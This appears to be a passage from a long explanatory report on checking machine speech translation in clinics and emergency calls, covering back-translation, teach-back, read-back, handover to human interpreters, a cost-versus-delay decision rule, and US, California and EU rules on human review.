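Physicians using back-translation in Mehandru and colleagues' experiment caught over 90% of the most dangerous errors, perhaps because they knew which details mattered. Catching an error also depends on where the feedback appears. The error highlights were on the Spanish text, which the participants could not read, and one participant called this "so pointless".

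The test may have made back-translation look better than it is in practice. Most of the unsafe translations were correct translations into which a language model had deliberately inserted errors, for example by changing a fact or leaving out a phrase. A changed fact will usually show up in the back-translation. But translation software also makes errors like *mantenga*, where a word with two meanings is translated in the wrong sense and the back-translation still looks right.

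### Turning a comparison into questions

The question-and-answer tables come from *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), a method for people who cannot read the translation. Suppose the English sentence is "Take two tablets twice a day for seven days". A language model breaks it into separate facts: two tablets at a time, twice a day, for seven days. A second model discards any that contradict the sentence. The first model then writes questions from the remaining facts, such as "For how many days should the patient take the tablets?"

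Next, the language model answers each question twice, once from the original sentence and once from the back-translation. If the Spanish left out the seven days, the first answer would be "seven days" and the second would be something like "not stated". In the user study, matching answers appeared in orange and differing ones in blue, so readers could go straight to the differences. One participant wrote that they had missed "small but seriously important words" that the tables revealed.

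The tables depend on the back-translation, so they can hide the same errors. If "Hold the tablets" comes back as "Hold the tablets", the two answers will agree even if the translation is wrong. Ki and colleagues argue that this should be uncommon because a good back-translation is unlikely to hide errors and will at worst add some that the translation didn't contain.

Their own results give some reason for doubt. They scored each translation by how many words the two sets of answers had in common, with 1 meaning identical. When a model inserted errors deliberately, the score fell from 0.815 for harmless misspellings to 0.496 for changes of meaning. In biomedical texts translated by software, where the errors arose naturally, it fell only from 0.736 for translations with no real error to 0.688 for those with a critical one. The two sets of texts differ in other ways too, but natural errors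 seem much harder to detect by back-translation.

The method also has trouble catching changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small". Such a change may not matter in travel advice, but it could when a patient describes pain.

In a simulation on the biomedical texts, a rule based on the AskQE score correctly accepted or rejected 75.75% of translations, more than rules based on other automatic scores. That was probably little better than accepting every translation without a check. Another rule, which rejected a translation only if more than five pairs of answers differed, was right 74.19% of the time, and it must have accepted nearly everything because the software wrote an average of 3.4 questions per translation. A rule that rejected translations after very few differences was right only 42% of the time, which suggests that most isolated differences were false alarms. Unlike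 a simple count, someone who reads the answers can dismiss a harmless difference in wording, but that takes time.

### More confidence without better translations

Besides accepting or rejecting a translation, people who use back-translation can reword the original and try again, as a doctor would in a consultation. Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, tested whether this leads to better translations.

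Researchers asked 52 English speakers to use translation software to write requests for online forms in Czech or Estonian, such as a special request to a hotel. Participants could keep changing their English until they were satisfied, then rated their confidence in the translation from 1 to 5. For each request, the researchers randomly varied whether participants saw a back-translation, highlights on words likely to cause errors, suggested paraphrases, or some combination of these. Native speakers then rated the translations from 1 to 5.

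Across 2,486 completed requests, back-translation raised people's confidence by 0.6 points, but the researchers found no significant effect on overall translation quality. Average quality ratings were between 4.19 and 4.26 in the conditions that included a back-translation and between 4.12 and 4.17 in those with only the other aids. Confidence was generally a poor guide to quality, with a correlation of only 0.14 (1 would be perfect).

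Rewording helped in some cases. One participant wrote "I teach my son English", and the Czech translation meant that he taught his son an Englishman. Changing "English" to "English language" solved the problem. But when another participant replaced "my ID has expired" with "my ID is out of date", the Czech got worse.

Zouhar and colleagues also compared participants' earlier attempts with their final versions. When back-translation was the only aid, the final translations matched the participants' English better, by 0.33 points, but that English matched the message they were supposed to send less well, by 0.24 points. Overall, the final translations conveyed the intended message only 0.10 points better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

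A doctor could make the same trade without noticing. If "take this with food, but not with milk or antacids" keeps coming back garbled, she may shorten it to "take this with food". The shorter version comes back perfectly, but the patient isn't warned about milk or antacids.

### Checking speech during a conversation

All these experiments used written text, and participants could take their time, whereas a doctor has a few seconds before the patient reacts. Participants in Zouhar and colleagues' study spent a median of 49 seconds on each request. Those deciding what to share with a neighbour took about 45 seconds per translation, including both decisions and the surveys.

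To stop an error before the patient hears it, the phone would have to hold the audio until the doctor approved the back-translation. If she spoke 100 times in a consultation and took five seconds to read and approve each back-translation, that would add more than eight minutes, not counting any time spent rewording. Showing a table of questions and answers would take longer still, since Ki and colleagues' tables took nearly three times as long to generate as their back-translations.

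Comparing the transcript with the back-translation misses recognition errors, as does a confidence score based on the transcript. To catch them, the doctor has to compare the back-translation with what she remembers saying, which is harder when she is already thinking about the next question. If the software back-translates its Spanish text, the check also doesn't cover the synthetic voice, which might mispronounce the name of the drug.

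A more basic limit is that only the speaker can check a back-translation. The doctor can check what the phone told the patient, but when the patient speaks, translating the English back produces a language she cannot read. She therefore cannot check the translations of what the patient says, which may be the less reliable ones. In *Using Voice-to-Voice Machine Translation to Overcome Language Barriers in Clinical Communication* (Hudelson and Chappuis, 2024), health professionals in Geneva used a phone app in 52 real consultations. They thought the patient had understood them well enough in 77% of consultations, and that they had understood the patient in 71%. With patients who spoke non-European languages, the figures were 56% and 39%.

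Patients could check their own words instead. *A Medical Translation Assistant for Non–English-Speaking Caregivers of Children* proposes an app in which a Spanish-speaking carer writes a message, sees it translated into English and back into Spanish, and edits it until they are satisfied. That might work for a parent writing from home, but it would be much harder for a patient in pain and impossible for one who cannot read. Hudelson and Chappuis watched two patients who could not read try the phone app. Both became visibly upset and had trouble remembering to tap the microphone, and staff called an interpreter.

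### Asking the patient instead

Teach-back, in which patients repeat the plan in their own words, can reveal an error that back-translation hides. A patient who has heard *mantenga las pastillas* might reply in Spanish, "I'll keep taking them until Friday." The software would probably translate that correctly, and the doctor would notice the mistake. Teach-back works here because a person interprets the Spanish before it is translated back into English. It also catches problems other than mistranslation, such as a badly pronounced word or a patient who heard every word but misunderstood the plan.

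The software can still mistranslate the reply and make a correct answer sound wrong or, less often, a wrong answer sound right. The second error is more likely if the patient just repeats the sentence. *Mantener las pastillas hasta el viernes* may come back as "hold the tablets until Friday", which tells the doctor no more than a back-translation would. A concrete question such as "What will you do with these tablets tomorrow morning?" avoids this problem because the patient has to say whether he will take them.

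Such questions should not depend on the speaker's tone. In Geneva, when only a rising voice marked "You don't have hypertension?" as a question, the app translated it as a statement. A yes is also weak evidence, as the car search in Kansas showed.

The request for teach-back can itself be mistranslated. *Corpus of Cross-lingual Dialogues with Minutes and Detection of Misunderstandings* (2025) reports that some people who held meetings through translation software complained of serious problems with sentences about the conversation itself, such as a question about who should speak first. One mistranslation of this kind seemed to introduce a new topic. "Please tell me in your own words what I just said" is also a sentence about the conversation. A clinic could have it recorded in advance, like a call-taker's standard questions.

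The study of translated requests by Attanasio and colleagues gives some indirect support for asking about content. The Portuguese speakers' share of correct answers correlated with usability at 0.63, compared with 0.56 for a bilingual checker's overall quality score. The advantage was greatest among the best translations, where an overall score hardly separated the usable ones from the rest. But the bilingual checkers marked the answers directly, whereas in teach-back the software would have to translate the answers first.

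Read-back works in the other direction and is the main check a doctor has on the patient's words. The doctor or call-taker repeats what the patient or caller seems to have said, and the software translates it back for them to confirm. Suppose a caller gives her house number as 15 and the recogniser produces "50". The call-taker reads back "fifty", the caller hears "fifty" in Vietnamese, and she can object. Read-back is in effect a back-translation that the caller judges, so it can also miss an error that the second translation reverses. Errors in numbers are unlikely to be reversed this way, so read-back is well suited to addresses and doses.

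A read-back needs at least two more translated messages, one for the question and one for the answer. At LingualAI's average of 9.7 seconds per message, those two take about 19 seconds. A call-taker can avoid delaying the ambulance by sending it to the address she has and reading the address back while it is on the way.

The recogniser can get a street name wrong even when the speaker spells it aloud. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026) describes software that asks speakers about words it may have misheard. In one example, a few rounds of questions reduced the word error rate for a passage about finance from 41.0% to 2.4%. In another, the user spelled out "D-U-N-Z-O" and the software still produced "Zoe".

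### Checking only what could hurt someone

Nobody will check every sentence in these ways, and most sentences don't need it. A mistranslated remark about the waiting room, for example, does no harm. A doctor could check only doses, drug names, allergies, instructions to stop or start a treatment and, on an emergency call, the address. If ten utterances in a consultation contain such an item and each check takes 20 seconds, the checks add a little over three minutes.

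This selects sentences by how serious an error would be, whereas a confidence signal selects them by how likely an error is. The two selections overlap to some extent. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) lists rare words, names and similar-sounding words among the common sources of error in speech translation. These categories include words that could be dangerous to get wrong, such as drug names, which are often rare, street names, and numbers that sound alike, such as "fifteen" and "fifty".

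More than a decade ago, researchers at Raytheon BBN Technologies tested a system that checks selectively. *Active Error Detection and Resolution for Speech-to-Speech Translation*, by Prasad, Kumar and colleagues, describes how the system looks for risky items in what the speaker has said, such as unfamiliar names, idioms, words that sound alike and words with several meanings, and asks the speaker to clarify them. Such a system could ask the doctor, in English, whether "hold" means "stop taking" or "keep" before it says anything to the patient. That would prevent the hidden error, which back-translation cannot reveal.

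*Interactive Error Resolution Strategies for Speech-to-Speech Translation Systems* (Kumar, Roy and colleagues, 2013) reports that, in an evaluation from English into Iraqi Arabic, these questions raised the share of problem items conveyed correctly by 34 percentage points. This large improvement supports asking about selected items. But the developers evaluated their own system, and the result concerns items likely to be mistranslated, not medically dangerous ones. Current software would make fewer of these errors, so the gain today might be smaller.

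The developers of Converser, a speech translator for healthcare, prioritised letting users verify and correct its output because mistakes could be serious, according to MultiLingual's *Automatic interpretation for health care*. Kaiser Permanente, a large American healthcare organisation, piloted it in San Francisco in 2011. *Adjusting Interaction Levels in a Speech Translation System for Healthcare* (Seligman and Dillinger, 2015) explains that the developers then revised it so that the amount of checking could vary, which suggests that one level did not suit every exchange.

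An earlier Converser feature, "Translation Shortcuts", addresses the time problem more directly. It lets users reuse a sentence that someone has already verified without verifying it again (Dillinger and Seligman, 2006, *Converser™*). A clinic that prescribes the same few antibiotics every day could have a bilingual clinician approve the standard instructions once.

For some items, the safest check avoids translation. In Geneva, some of the smoothest consultations were those in which staff wrote down numbers and the names of medicines. A patient who can read numerals has a reason to ask if he hears "fifty" but sees "15 mg" on paper. The doctor can also point to the box or put the right number of tablets on the table.

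Selective checks still depend on someone recognising that an item needs checking. If a patient mentions halfway through a long story that an antibiotic once gave her a rash, and the software leaves it out, the doctor sees nothing on the screen to read back. The doctor can reduce that risk by asking every patient directly about allergies and reading the answer back, even if the patient doesn't seem to have mentioned any.

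## When should the machine hand over to a human interpreter?

Even with careful read-backs, the doctor is relying on software whose translations she cannot judge. A human interpreter, usually joining by phone or video, understands both languages. But interpreters cost money and take time to reach, so a clinic has to decide which conversations need one, and someone has to notice when such a conversation has begun.

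### Who notices

| Trigger | Who has to notice | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A topic chosen in advance, such as consent, bad news or a change of medicine | Whoever books the appointment, or the doctor | A routine conversation that turns serious |
| The patient's language | Reception staff, or software that detects the language | Dialects, and patients whom the software understands unusually badly |
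| A low confidence score | The software | Harmful errors that score well |
| A request | The patient or the doctor | Errors that neither of them suspects |
| Signs of confusion | Usually the doctor | A patient who has clearly understood the wrong thing |

Of these triggers, only topic can bring in an interpreter before a serious conversation starts, whatever the language. *AI and Language Access in Health Care* (Haynes, 2026), a report for the California Health Care Foundation, sketches a scheme based on topic. A human would interpret consent discussions, end-of-life decisions, mental health visits, new cancer diagnoses and severe emergencies such as strokes. Software alone could handle appointments, directions and nonurgent messages. For situations in between, such as routine follow-up visits, software would work with some human review or with an interpreter readily available.

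Haynes illustrates a routine follow-up with the questions "How are you feeling? Any new issues?" A patient might answer that he has had chest pain since Tuesday, or that he no longer wants to live. Either answer means the conversation now needs a human interpreter, but the doctor learns this only from the software's translation. If the software leaves out the chest pain, she has no reason to call an interpreter.

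A program could detect the change of topic instead. Opalite Health, a start-up that sells AI interpretation, sorts content into three levels of risk and automatically flags the upper two for human review, according to Haynes. The flagging doesn't depend on the doctor's attention. But if the program sorts the recogniser's transcript, it will miss a serious topic that the recogniser has garbled.

Accuracy also depends on the combination of language and topic. California health officials told Haynes that a model with 95% accuracy on Spanish discharge summaries might fall below 80% on mental health material in Hmong or Tagalog. A list of approved languages is therefore too crude unless it also specifies the permitted uses for each.

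A single low score is not a good enough reason to call an interpreter. The quality labels that Mehandru and colleagues tested would flag roughly 75 of 200 utterances, so a clinic that responded to the first warning would call an interpreter for almost every consultation. Several warnings close together might be more informative, since they could mean that the software cannot process the patient's accent or filter out the noise in the room. Waiting for several warnings would still miss a single fluent mistake about a dose.

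Patients can ask for an interpreter only if they know that one is available. The request may also have to pass through the software, which can mistranslate sentences about the conversation itself. A button labelled in the patient's language would avoid this. Some patients may prefer the software, for example if the only interpreter of their language knows their family. The US health department's *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (HHS Office for Civil Rights, 2024) generally advises requesting a different interpreter in that situation, but a small community may not have another.

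Signs of confusion worked as a trigger for handover with the two patients in Geneva who became upset with the phone app, because staff could see their distress. A call-taker could not see a patient's distress, and a patient who hears a clear but wrong dose may look calm.

An interpreter who joins halfway through also doesn't know what the software has told the patient. She should first go back over anything that would be dangerous to get wrong, such as doses, allergies and whatever the patient has agreed to. Similarly, when an untrained adult interprets in an emergency, American regulations require the qualified interpreter who arrives later to confirm or supplement what was said. A transcript in both languages would make this check quicker, provided she keeps in mind that the software may have recorded people's words incorrectly.

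### Weighing errors against delay

Whether a handover is worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents and what the wait costs. Let *p*ₘ be the chance that the machine makes a harmful error in the rest of the conversation, and *p*ₕ the chance that a human interpreter does. *H* is the cost of such an error and *D* the cost of delaying the conversation until the interpreter joins. The doctor should hand over when

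(*p*ₘ − *p*ₕ) × *H* > *D*

The left side is the expected harm that the interpreter prevents. *H* and *D* can be in any unit, as long as both use the same one.

Suppose a surgeon is about to ask for consent to an operation. The machine has a 5% chance of making a harmful error, and the interpreter has a 1% chance. If an error does 1,000 units of harm and waiting for the interpreter does 10, using the interpreter prevents an expected 0.04 × 1,000 = 40 units of harm. That is more than the 10 units caused by the delay, so the surgeon should wait.

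Suppose that a caller's husband is in cardiac arrest. The error figures are the same, but the harm from delay is 100 because nobody is doing chest compressions. Since 40 is less than 100, the call-taker should start with the machine and connect an interpreter in the meantime. The interpreter should take over once on the line, because there is then no further delay to weigh.

These numbers are invented, and no clinic knows its error rates this precisely. The doctor only needs to know whether the machine's error rate exceeds the interpreter's by more than *D*/*H*. That threshold is 10/1,000, or one percentage point, for the consent discussion and ten points for the cardiac arrest. A surgeon who has seen any of the published error rates could reasonably conclude that the software is more than one point worse than an interpreter.

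The rule also shows a weakness in sorting conversations by topic alone. Haynes's scheme reserves strokes, heart attacks and sepsis for human interpreters because an error could be disastrous, but so could a delay. A human is the better choice if one is already on the line. If not, a ban on software might leave the patient waiting without any interpretation.

The left side of the rule depends on the language. Feinberg and colleagues found that Google Translate's rate of clinically significant errors was 57 percentage points higher than the interpreters' in Burmese, but only seven points higher in Amharic. If the delay causes 10 units of harm, handing over one such passage is worthwhile in Burmese when an error would cause more than about 18 units, but in Amharic only when it would cause more than about 140. The samples are tiny, but the benefit of a handover clearly depends on how good the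 interpreter is.

If software became safer than interpreters, the left side would be negative and accuracy would be no reason to hand over, however serious the topic. Opalite advertises a peer-reviewed study with Johns Hopkins Medicine in which, according to Haynes's summary, Opalite's translation quality was better than that of certified interpreters. Better average quality does not prove a lower rate of harmful errors, as the LingualAI trial illustrated. Some reasons to prefer a human also have little to do with accuracy. A patient learning that he has cancer may want a person in the conversation, and the rule leaves that out unless the clinic counts his distress as part of the cost.

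### How long it takes to reach an interpreter

The cost of delay depends mainly on how long the interpreter takes to join. If each minute of waiting costs *d*, the longest wait worth accepting is

*t* = (*p*ₘ − *p*ₕ) × *H* / *d*

In the consent example, suppose the cost of 10 was for a ten-minute wait, which is a cost of 1 per minute. The surgeon should then wait up to 40 minutes for an interpreter, and could rebook the discussion if the wait would be longer. In the cardiac arrest example, suppose the cost of 100 was for a one-minute wait. The longest acceptable wait is then 24 seconds.

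Some interpreting services are now about that fast. In November 2025, the Prince Charles Hospital in Queensland announced an emergency department trial of an iPad app that connects staff to certified interpreters at any hour. A health officer there said a similar trial in another Australian state had average waits of 36 seconds across all languages and 20 seconds for common ones such as Arabic, Mandarin and Spanish (Metro North Health, *On-demand video interpreter service reducing barriers to healthcare*, 2025). Patients had previously waited up to several hours. Under the invented figures above, it would be worth pausing the conversation for an interpreter who is 20 seconds away, but starting with the machine if the wait is 36 seconds.

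Other reported waits are longer. The dispatch supervisor in Presidio County estimated that connecting to a telephone interpreter took at least a minute, and the family physician who turned to Google Translate had been on hold for 15 minutes. None of these figures comes from a published study of waiting times, and a doctor can learn little from averages about the longest waits, which tend to be for rare languages and on night shifts. The Queensland app partly addresses long waits by offering a phone call if no video interpreter answers within 20 seconds, because more interpreters are available by phone.

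Sharing interpreters widely also shortens waits. Suppose one interpreter stands by for five machine-interpreted conversations, each of which needs her 10% of the time, independently of the others. When one conversation needs her, there is a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) that at least one of the other four does too. At the same ratio, ten interpreters can cover fifty such conversations, and the chance that all ten are needed elsewhere is about 2%. A large national service can therefore respond faster than a single hospital with the same number of interpreters per patient. This doesn't help much with a language that only two or three interpreters in the country speak.

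Cost also affects the decision. Haynes reports typical prices of $2–$5 a minute for telephone interpreting, so a 20-minute consultation would cost $40–$100. An in-person interpreter costs $45–$150 or more an hour, often with a minimum charge. According to procurement documents cited by Echo Live, St James's hospital in Dublin needed an in-person interpreter for the "vast majority" of its bookings, and most bookings took less than an hour. The hospital wants software for urgent needs and for short appointments with quick questions about medical history. In both cases, the wait for an interpreter or the fee is large compared with the length of the conversation. But a short conversation about medical history can still be risky, because it includes allergies.

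### Interpreters and software working together

A clinic can use both a machine and a human interpreter in the same conversation. One way is to have a human listen while the machine interprets. Opalite's system, for example, lets staff view and correct translations as they happen. But the patient may already have acted on a mistranslation by the time it is corrected, and a listener who follows every sentence in both languages is doing most of an interpreter's work. The arrangement saves effort only if the listener follows several conversations at once, and then she will miss some of what is said.

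The reverse arrangement, in which the human interprets and the software helps, has a stronger basis because the interpreter sees the machine's output before the patient hears anything and is competent to reject it. *Integrating automatic speech recognition into remote healthcare interpreting* (Tan, Braun and Orăsan, 2025) tested this with four trainee interpreters, who worked through four scripted consultations between a kidney specialist and a patient, in English and Chinese. The speech recogniser got roughly 15–20% of the English words wrong. After each utterance, the screen showed one of four things: nothing, only the numbers and medical terms with their translations, the full transcript with those translations, or a summary by ChatGPT.

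The researchers scored the interpreting from English into Chinese with this formula:

accuracy = (*N* − *T*) / *N* × 100

*N* is the number of words in the interpreter's version. *T* is the sum of the error points, with 0.25 for each minor error, 0.5 for each major error and 1 for each critical error. A critical error gives an utterance an entirely new meaning.

| What the interpreter saw | Average accuracy |
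|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.60 |
| Numbers and medical terms | 97.12 |
| Full transcript | 98.80 |
| ChatGPT summary | 98.72 |

With the full transcript, interpreters lost 1.2 points per hundred words instead of 3.4, and omissions fell by 74%. Their delivery was somewhat worse, with more pauses and "ums", though one participant made half of the style errors.

The transcript also introduced errors. When the doctor prescribed a steroid "at 60 mg daily", the recogniser produced "60 minutes", and an interpreter told the patient in Chinese to take it for about 60 minutes a day. In another sentence, the recogniser dropped the word "oedema" (swelling) and the interpreter replaced it with "allergies". Three of the four interpreters believed they relied mainly on their own listening, but their errors and eye movements suggested to Tan and colleagues that they often consulted the screen. Even with a correct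 transcript, one interpreter told the patient that his badly controlled diabetes was well controlled.

This was a pilot meant to test the method, and four trainees are too few to establish the size of the benefit. They also could not take notes, because doing so would have interfered with the eye tracker. Interpreters normally rely on notes, so the study may have exaggerated how much a transcript adds. Like other averages, the accuracy score can hide a serious mistake, since one critical error in 600 words lowers it by less than 0.2 points. Still, a trained interpreter has some chance of recognising "60 minutes" as nonsense, whereas an automatic chain would pass it on.

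### What hospitals allow

Hospitals in the published pilots have mostly used AI for written material. None of the six organisations in Haynes's case studies describes routine AI interpretation between clinicians and patients. Children's Hospital Los Angeles uses Jaide Health's software to draft Spanish discharge instructions, which its interpreters correct before families receive them. The work on each discharge fell from about two hours to 5–10 minutes. Jaide's own evaluation, based on the interpreters' feedback, rated over 99% of the Spanish summaries medically acceptable.

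Asian Health Services in Oakland and the Health Plan of San Joaquin also use AI drafts for documents but leave all interpreting to humans. State health officials explained to Haynes that in interpretation, "there's no time for a human to check or fix it".

Contra Costa Health, a county system, requires a human to be involved in all direct communication with patients. It makes a limited exception for emergencies, when clinicians may use AI to share test results or treatment instructions if they cannot get an interpreter. This condition is easy to apply because the clinician knows whether an interpreter has answered. But it allows AI when the information is most urgent, so the county also needs a way to check afterwards what patients heard.

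Commercial use has gone further than these pilots. Haynes says No Barrier, another start-up, operates at more than 150 sites in 12 states, with human interpreters available to take over. Opalite's customers already use its software for clinical discussions. LanguageLine, which warns about AI on emergency calls, also sells an automated interpreter that can pass a conversation to a human. A company that offers both automated and human interpreting could make the handover faster, since staff would not have to contact another provider.

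In Melbourne, Monash Health is evaluating its live translation tool in clinical settings. According to its announcement, *Partnering to develop and rollout world-leading AI language translation tool in hospitals*, professional interpreters will remain important when care is complex or a conversation is sensitive. The handover therefore depends on the topic, and staff will have to decide what counts as complex. The announcement includes no results on accuracy or on how often staff call an interpreter, which other hospitals would most need to know.

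### The American rule on human review

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes almost every American hospital. Its regulations require these organisations to take "reasonable steps" to give people with limited English meaningful access to care. Where interpretation is required, they must offer a qualified interpreter free of charge, though the patient may decline.

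The federal rule *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (eCFR) requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation when the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source contains complex, technical or non-literal language. Most clinical conversations would meet at least one of these conditions.

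The duty to have a translator review the output makes sense for a discharge sheet, but a patient hears live speech before a translator could review it. The regulation sets no deadline for the review, presumably because its drafters had documents in mind.

Whether the definition covers all speech translation is also debatable. The eCFR's *Definitions* describe machine translation as "text-based", sometimes with audio input or output. That fits a system like LingualAI, which converts speech to text before translating it, but a newer model that translates speech directly into speech might fall outside the definition. But the health department's explanation of the rule in the Federal Register (2024) states that the definition covers speech as well as writing, and Youdelman and de Kervor (2025), in *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557 to Ensure Language Access*, read it the same way.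 A hospital would gain little from using a system outside the definition, since it would still have to offer an interpreter.

The same explanation says that if a paramedic has to treat someone urgently and has no other way to communicate, it may be reasonable to use machine translation while a colleague finds an interpreter. This is close to the decision rule in the cardiac arrest example, which is to start with the machine and connect a human meanwhile. A qualified translator must then check the machine's translation "as soon as practicable". But that check requires a record of both sides of the conversation, and the paramedic may have used a phone app that saves nothing.

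The department repeated this advice in its December 2024 letter to health organisations. The letter adds that organisations should warn patients of possible errors when no translator has to review a machine translation. Haynes takes the letter to mean that AI cannot replace a human interpreter in clinical, legal or consent discussions. The letter contains no such general ban, and as guidance it does not bind anyone by itself, but Haynes's rule is a sensible working policy given the duty to offer an interpreter.

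Some commenters on the draft rule suggested that hospitals should have to connect a patient to an interpreter within five minutes of bringing a video device into the room. The current text requires interpretation to be "timely" and includes standards for picture and sound, but it sets no time limit. Five minutes would be quick enough for most consent discussions but far too slow for a cardiac arrest, so a single limit would not have suited both.

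Federal policy has since moved towards machine translation without changing these duties. In March 2025, President Trump made English the official language of the United States by executive order. The Justice Department withdrew its main guidance on language access that April, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. In July, the Office of the Attorney General's *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025) encouraged federal agencies to consider using AI and machine translation responsibly to save money. The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* points out that this memo applies to the agencies, not to the hospitals they fund. The language requirements of Section 1557 were still in the code in July 2026.

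Even so, enforcement may weaken. The memo directs agencies to stop relying on rules covering unintentional discrimination under Title VI, an older civil rights law. A hospital that neglects interpreting to save money, rather than out of hostility, could then face less risk of a federal investigation under Title VI, though its duties under Section 1557 remain.

### California and the European Union

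California instead requires disclosure. Under the California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), a clinic that uses generative AI to produce communications about a patient's health must tell the patient that AI generated them and how to reach a human. For audio, the clinic must give the disclaimer aloud at the start and end of the interaction. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) listed this duty as existing law in August.

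The law doesn't mention interpretation, but it probably applies when a language model produces the translation, since its definition of generative AI covers synthetic text and audio. A disclaimer at the start could then prompt a handover, because it tells the patient that a human is available. But the law doesn't require this human to be an interpreter or specify the language of the disclaimer. A Vietnamese speaker could therefore get a disclaimer in English and the phone number of an English-speaking receptionist, which would be little help.

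California lets clinics omit the disclaimer if a licensed health care provider has read and reviewed the communication. This works for an AI-written message to an English-speaking patient, which the doctor can correct before sending, but it works poorly for translation. A doctor who speaks only English could not judge a Vietnamese translation, and a qualified translator usually has no licence to provide health care. The federal rule requires the translator's review, so a clinic that wants to omit the disclaimer may need both reviews.

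Another California bill, AB 1979, would prohibit basing clinical decisions solely on the output of decision-support software. As amended in April 2026, it counted educating patients and assessing their condition as clinical decisions, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The bill might cover a diagnosis that relies on a machine translation of the patient's symptoms, though it seems aimed at software that gives medical advice.

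The European Union's AI Act regulates oversight more directly, but only for uses it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too readily, disregard its output and stop it. High-risk uses include evaluating and classifying emergency calls and setting priorities for sending ambulances. A program like Copenhagen's cardiac arrest alarm would probably qualify, but software that only translates the caller's words probably would not, even though a mistranslated address can send the ambulance to the wrong place.

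The Act originally set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as emergency calls. A centre buying such a system should therefore check which date is in force. Even where Article 14 applies, the power to stop a system is of limited use to someone who cannot tell when it has gone wrong, such as a call-taker who speaks no Vietnamese and is relying on it to translate.

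### Strict limits and patients with no interpreter

Interpreters and their supporters generally want software to remain an aid. In 2024, SAFE-AI, an American task force on AI in interpreting, set out four principles: autonomy for the people who need interpreting, their safety, openness about quality, and accountability for errors. Autonomy implies that patients should know when software is interpreting and be able to choose a human. Lopez Vera (2026), in *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, goes further and argues that routinely replacing interpreters would normalise a lower standard of care for people with limited English. Lopez Vera thinks AI should be an optional supplement that clinicians and professional interpreters supervise.

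For many patients, no interpreter is available to take over from the machine. Contra Costa Health has 11 full-time interpreters for its hospitals, clinics and detention facilities. Staff told Haynes that patients had arrived in the emergency room and in labour speaking languages that neither these interpreters nor an outside telephone service could cover. One commenter on the federal rule described a small rural provider looking for an interpreter at midnight on a Saturday. The federal health department answered that it could consider location and timing when judging whether a provider had taken reasonable steps, but it did not explain what the provider should do for the patient that night.

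For such a patient, the alternative to the machine is a relative, a few gestures or silence, so *p*ₕ in the decision rule should instead be the chance of a harmful error with whichever of those is available. That chance could easily exceed the machine's. If it does, a strict ban on the machine would make the patient less safe, even if every interpreter is better than the software.

But patients who can't get an interpreter often speak the languages that software handles worst. Contra Costa's rarer languages include Khmu, from Laos, and Mayan languages. Monash's tool starts with ten common languages, and Jaide supports about 30 spoken ones. The argument for using software when interpreters are scarce is therefore strongest for a common language at an inconvenient hour, such as Spanish at three in the morning, and weaker for a language that hardly anyone can interpret.

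Another problem with the reply is that a hospital partly controls how long the wait for an interpreter is, so the wait can't be treated as fixed. If managers cut the interpreting budget because software handles most conversations, waits grow longer. Under the decision rule, longer waits justify using software in even more conversations, so Lopez Vera's lower standard could become normal without anyone choosing it.

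A clinic that allows software only when "no interpreter is available" should therefore record how long staff waited, for which language and why nobody answered. At Contra Costa, staff complained of dropped calls, outdated equipment and poor connections as well as rare languages. New equipment would immediately end some of those waits without changing who interprets.

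## What can monitoring do once the words have been spoken?

If nobody brings in an interpreter, the patient goes home having heard only the software's translation. Someone who finds a mistake later may still reach him before it causes harm, or at least keep other patients from hearing the same mistake.

### How much time is left

A clinic may have hours to correct a wrong dose instruction. The doctor can correct it while the patient is still in the room, and after he leaves, the clinic can phone him before he takes the tablets. Three weeks later it is probably too late to help him, but the clinic can still count the error when it decides whether to keep using the software.

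| Purpose | Time available | What the clinic needs | How much someone has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the conversation | Seconds or minutes | A bilingual person or a program following live, and a way to interrupt | Every sentence |
| Call patients back | Hours or days | Recordings, transcripts in both languages, a bilingual reviewer, working phone numbers and an interpreter for the calls | Every consultation |
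| Decide whether to keep the software | Weeks | Recordings, transcripts in both languages, a bilingual reviewer and a record of the software version | A representative sample |

A clinic that reviews ten of its 500 daily consultations can learn something about its error rate, but the review doesn't help patients in the other 490. Transcripts make the review faster, but only the recording can reveal a speech recognition error. If the review finds an error, the clinic needs a human interpreter for the call to the patient, because the same software might repeat it.

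### Alerts during the call

According to CISA, software at Hamilton County 911 in Tennessee detects keywords in live calls and alerts supervisors to critical incidents. The vendor Prepared's page *How are 911 centers using AI powered technology* quotes the centre's director, who says an alert goes out if the program detects violence or a person who is not breathing. The supervisor can then join the call. The centre handles an average of 2,000 to 2,500 calls for service a day, far more than supervisors could monitor, so the alerts help them choose which ones to listen to.

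But keyword alerts pick out serious calls, not mistranslated ones. If a caller says in Vietnamese that her husband isn't breathing and the software translates this as "he is tired", a search for English keywords finds nothing. A centre could also search the Vietnamese transcript, using a keyword list prepared by a translator. A Vietnamese keyword with no counterpart in the English text would suggest that the translation had lost something important. This search would still miss anything the speech recogniser transcribed wrongly. A supervisor who speaks only English could not check the translation herself, but she could connect an interpreter.

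The centre also uses an AI assistant, Evelyn, to answer its non-emergency lines, and a dedicated telecommunicator monitors all of Evelyn's calls, as WDEF's *Hamilton County 9-1-1 using AI to assist telecommunicators* reports. This works if the telecommunicator understands the conversation. To monitor live interpretation the same way, the centre would need someone on duty for every language.

A second AI model could check many languages at once. During the conversation it would have the same problems as a confidence signal, but afterwards it would have more time. The system that Popov and colleagues built, for example, could check the day's transcripts overnight. At 17 cents a passage, a ten-passage consultation would cost $1.70 to check, which is less than the price of one minute of telephone interpreting.

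### How well programs judge interpreting

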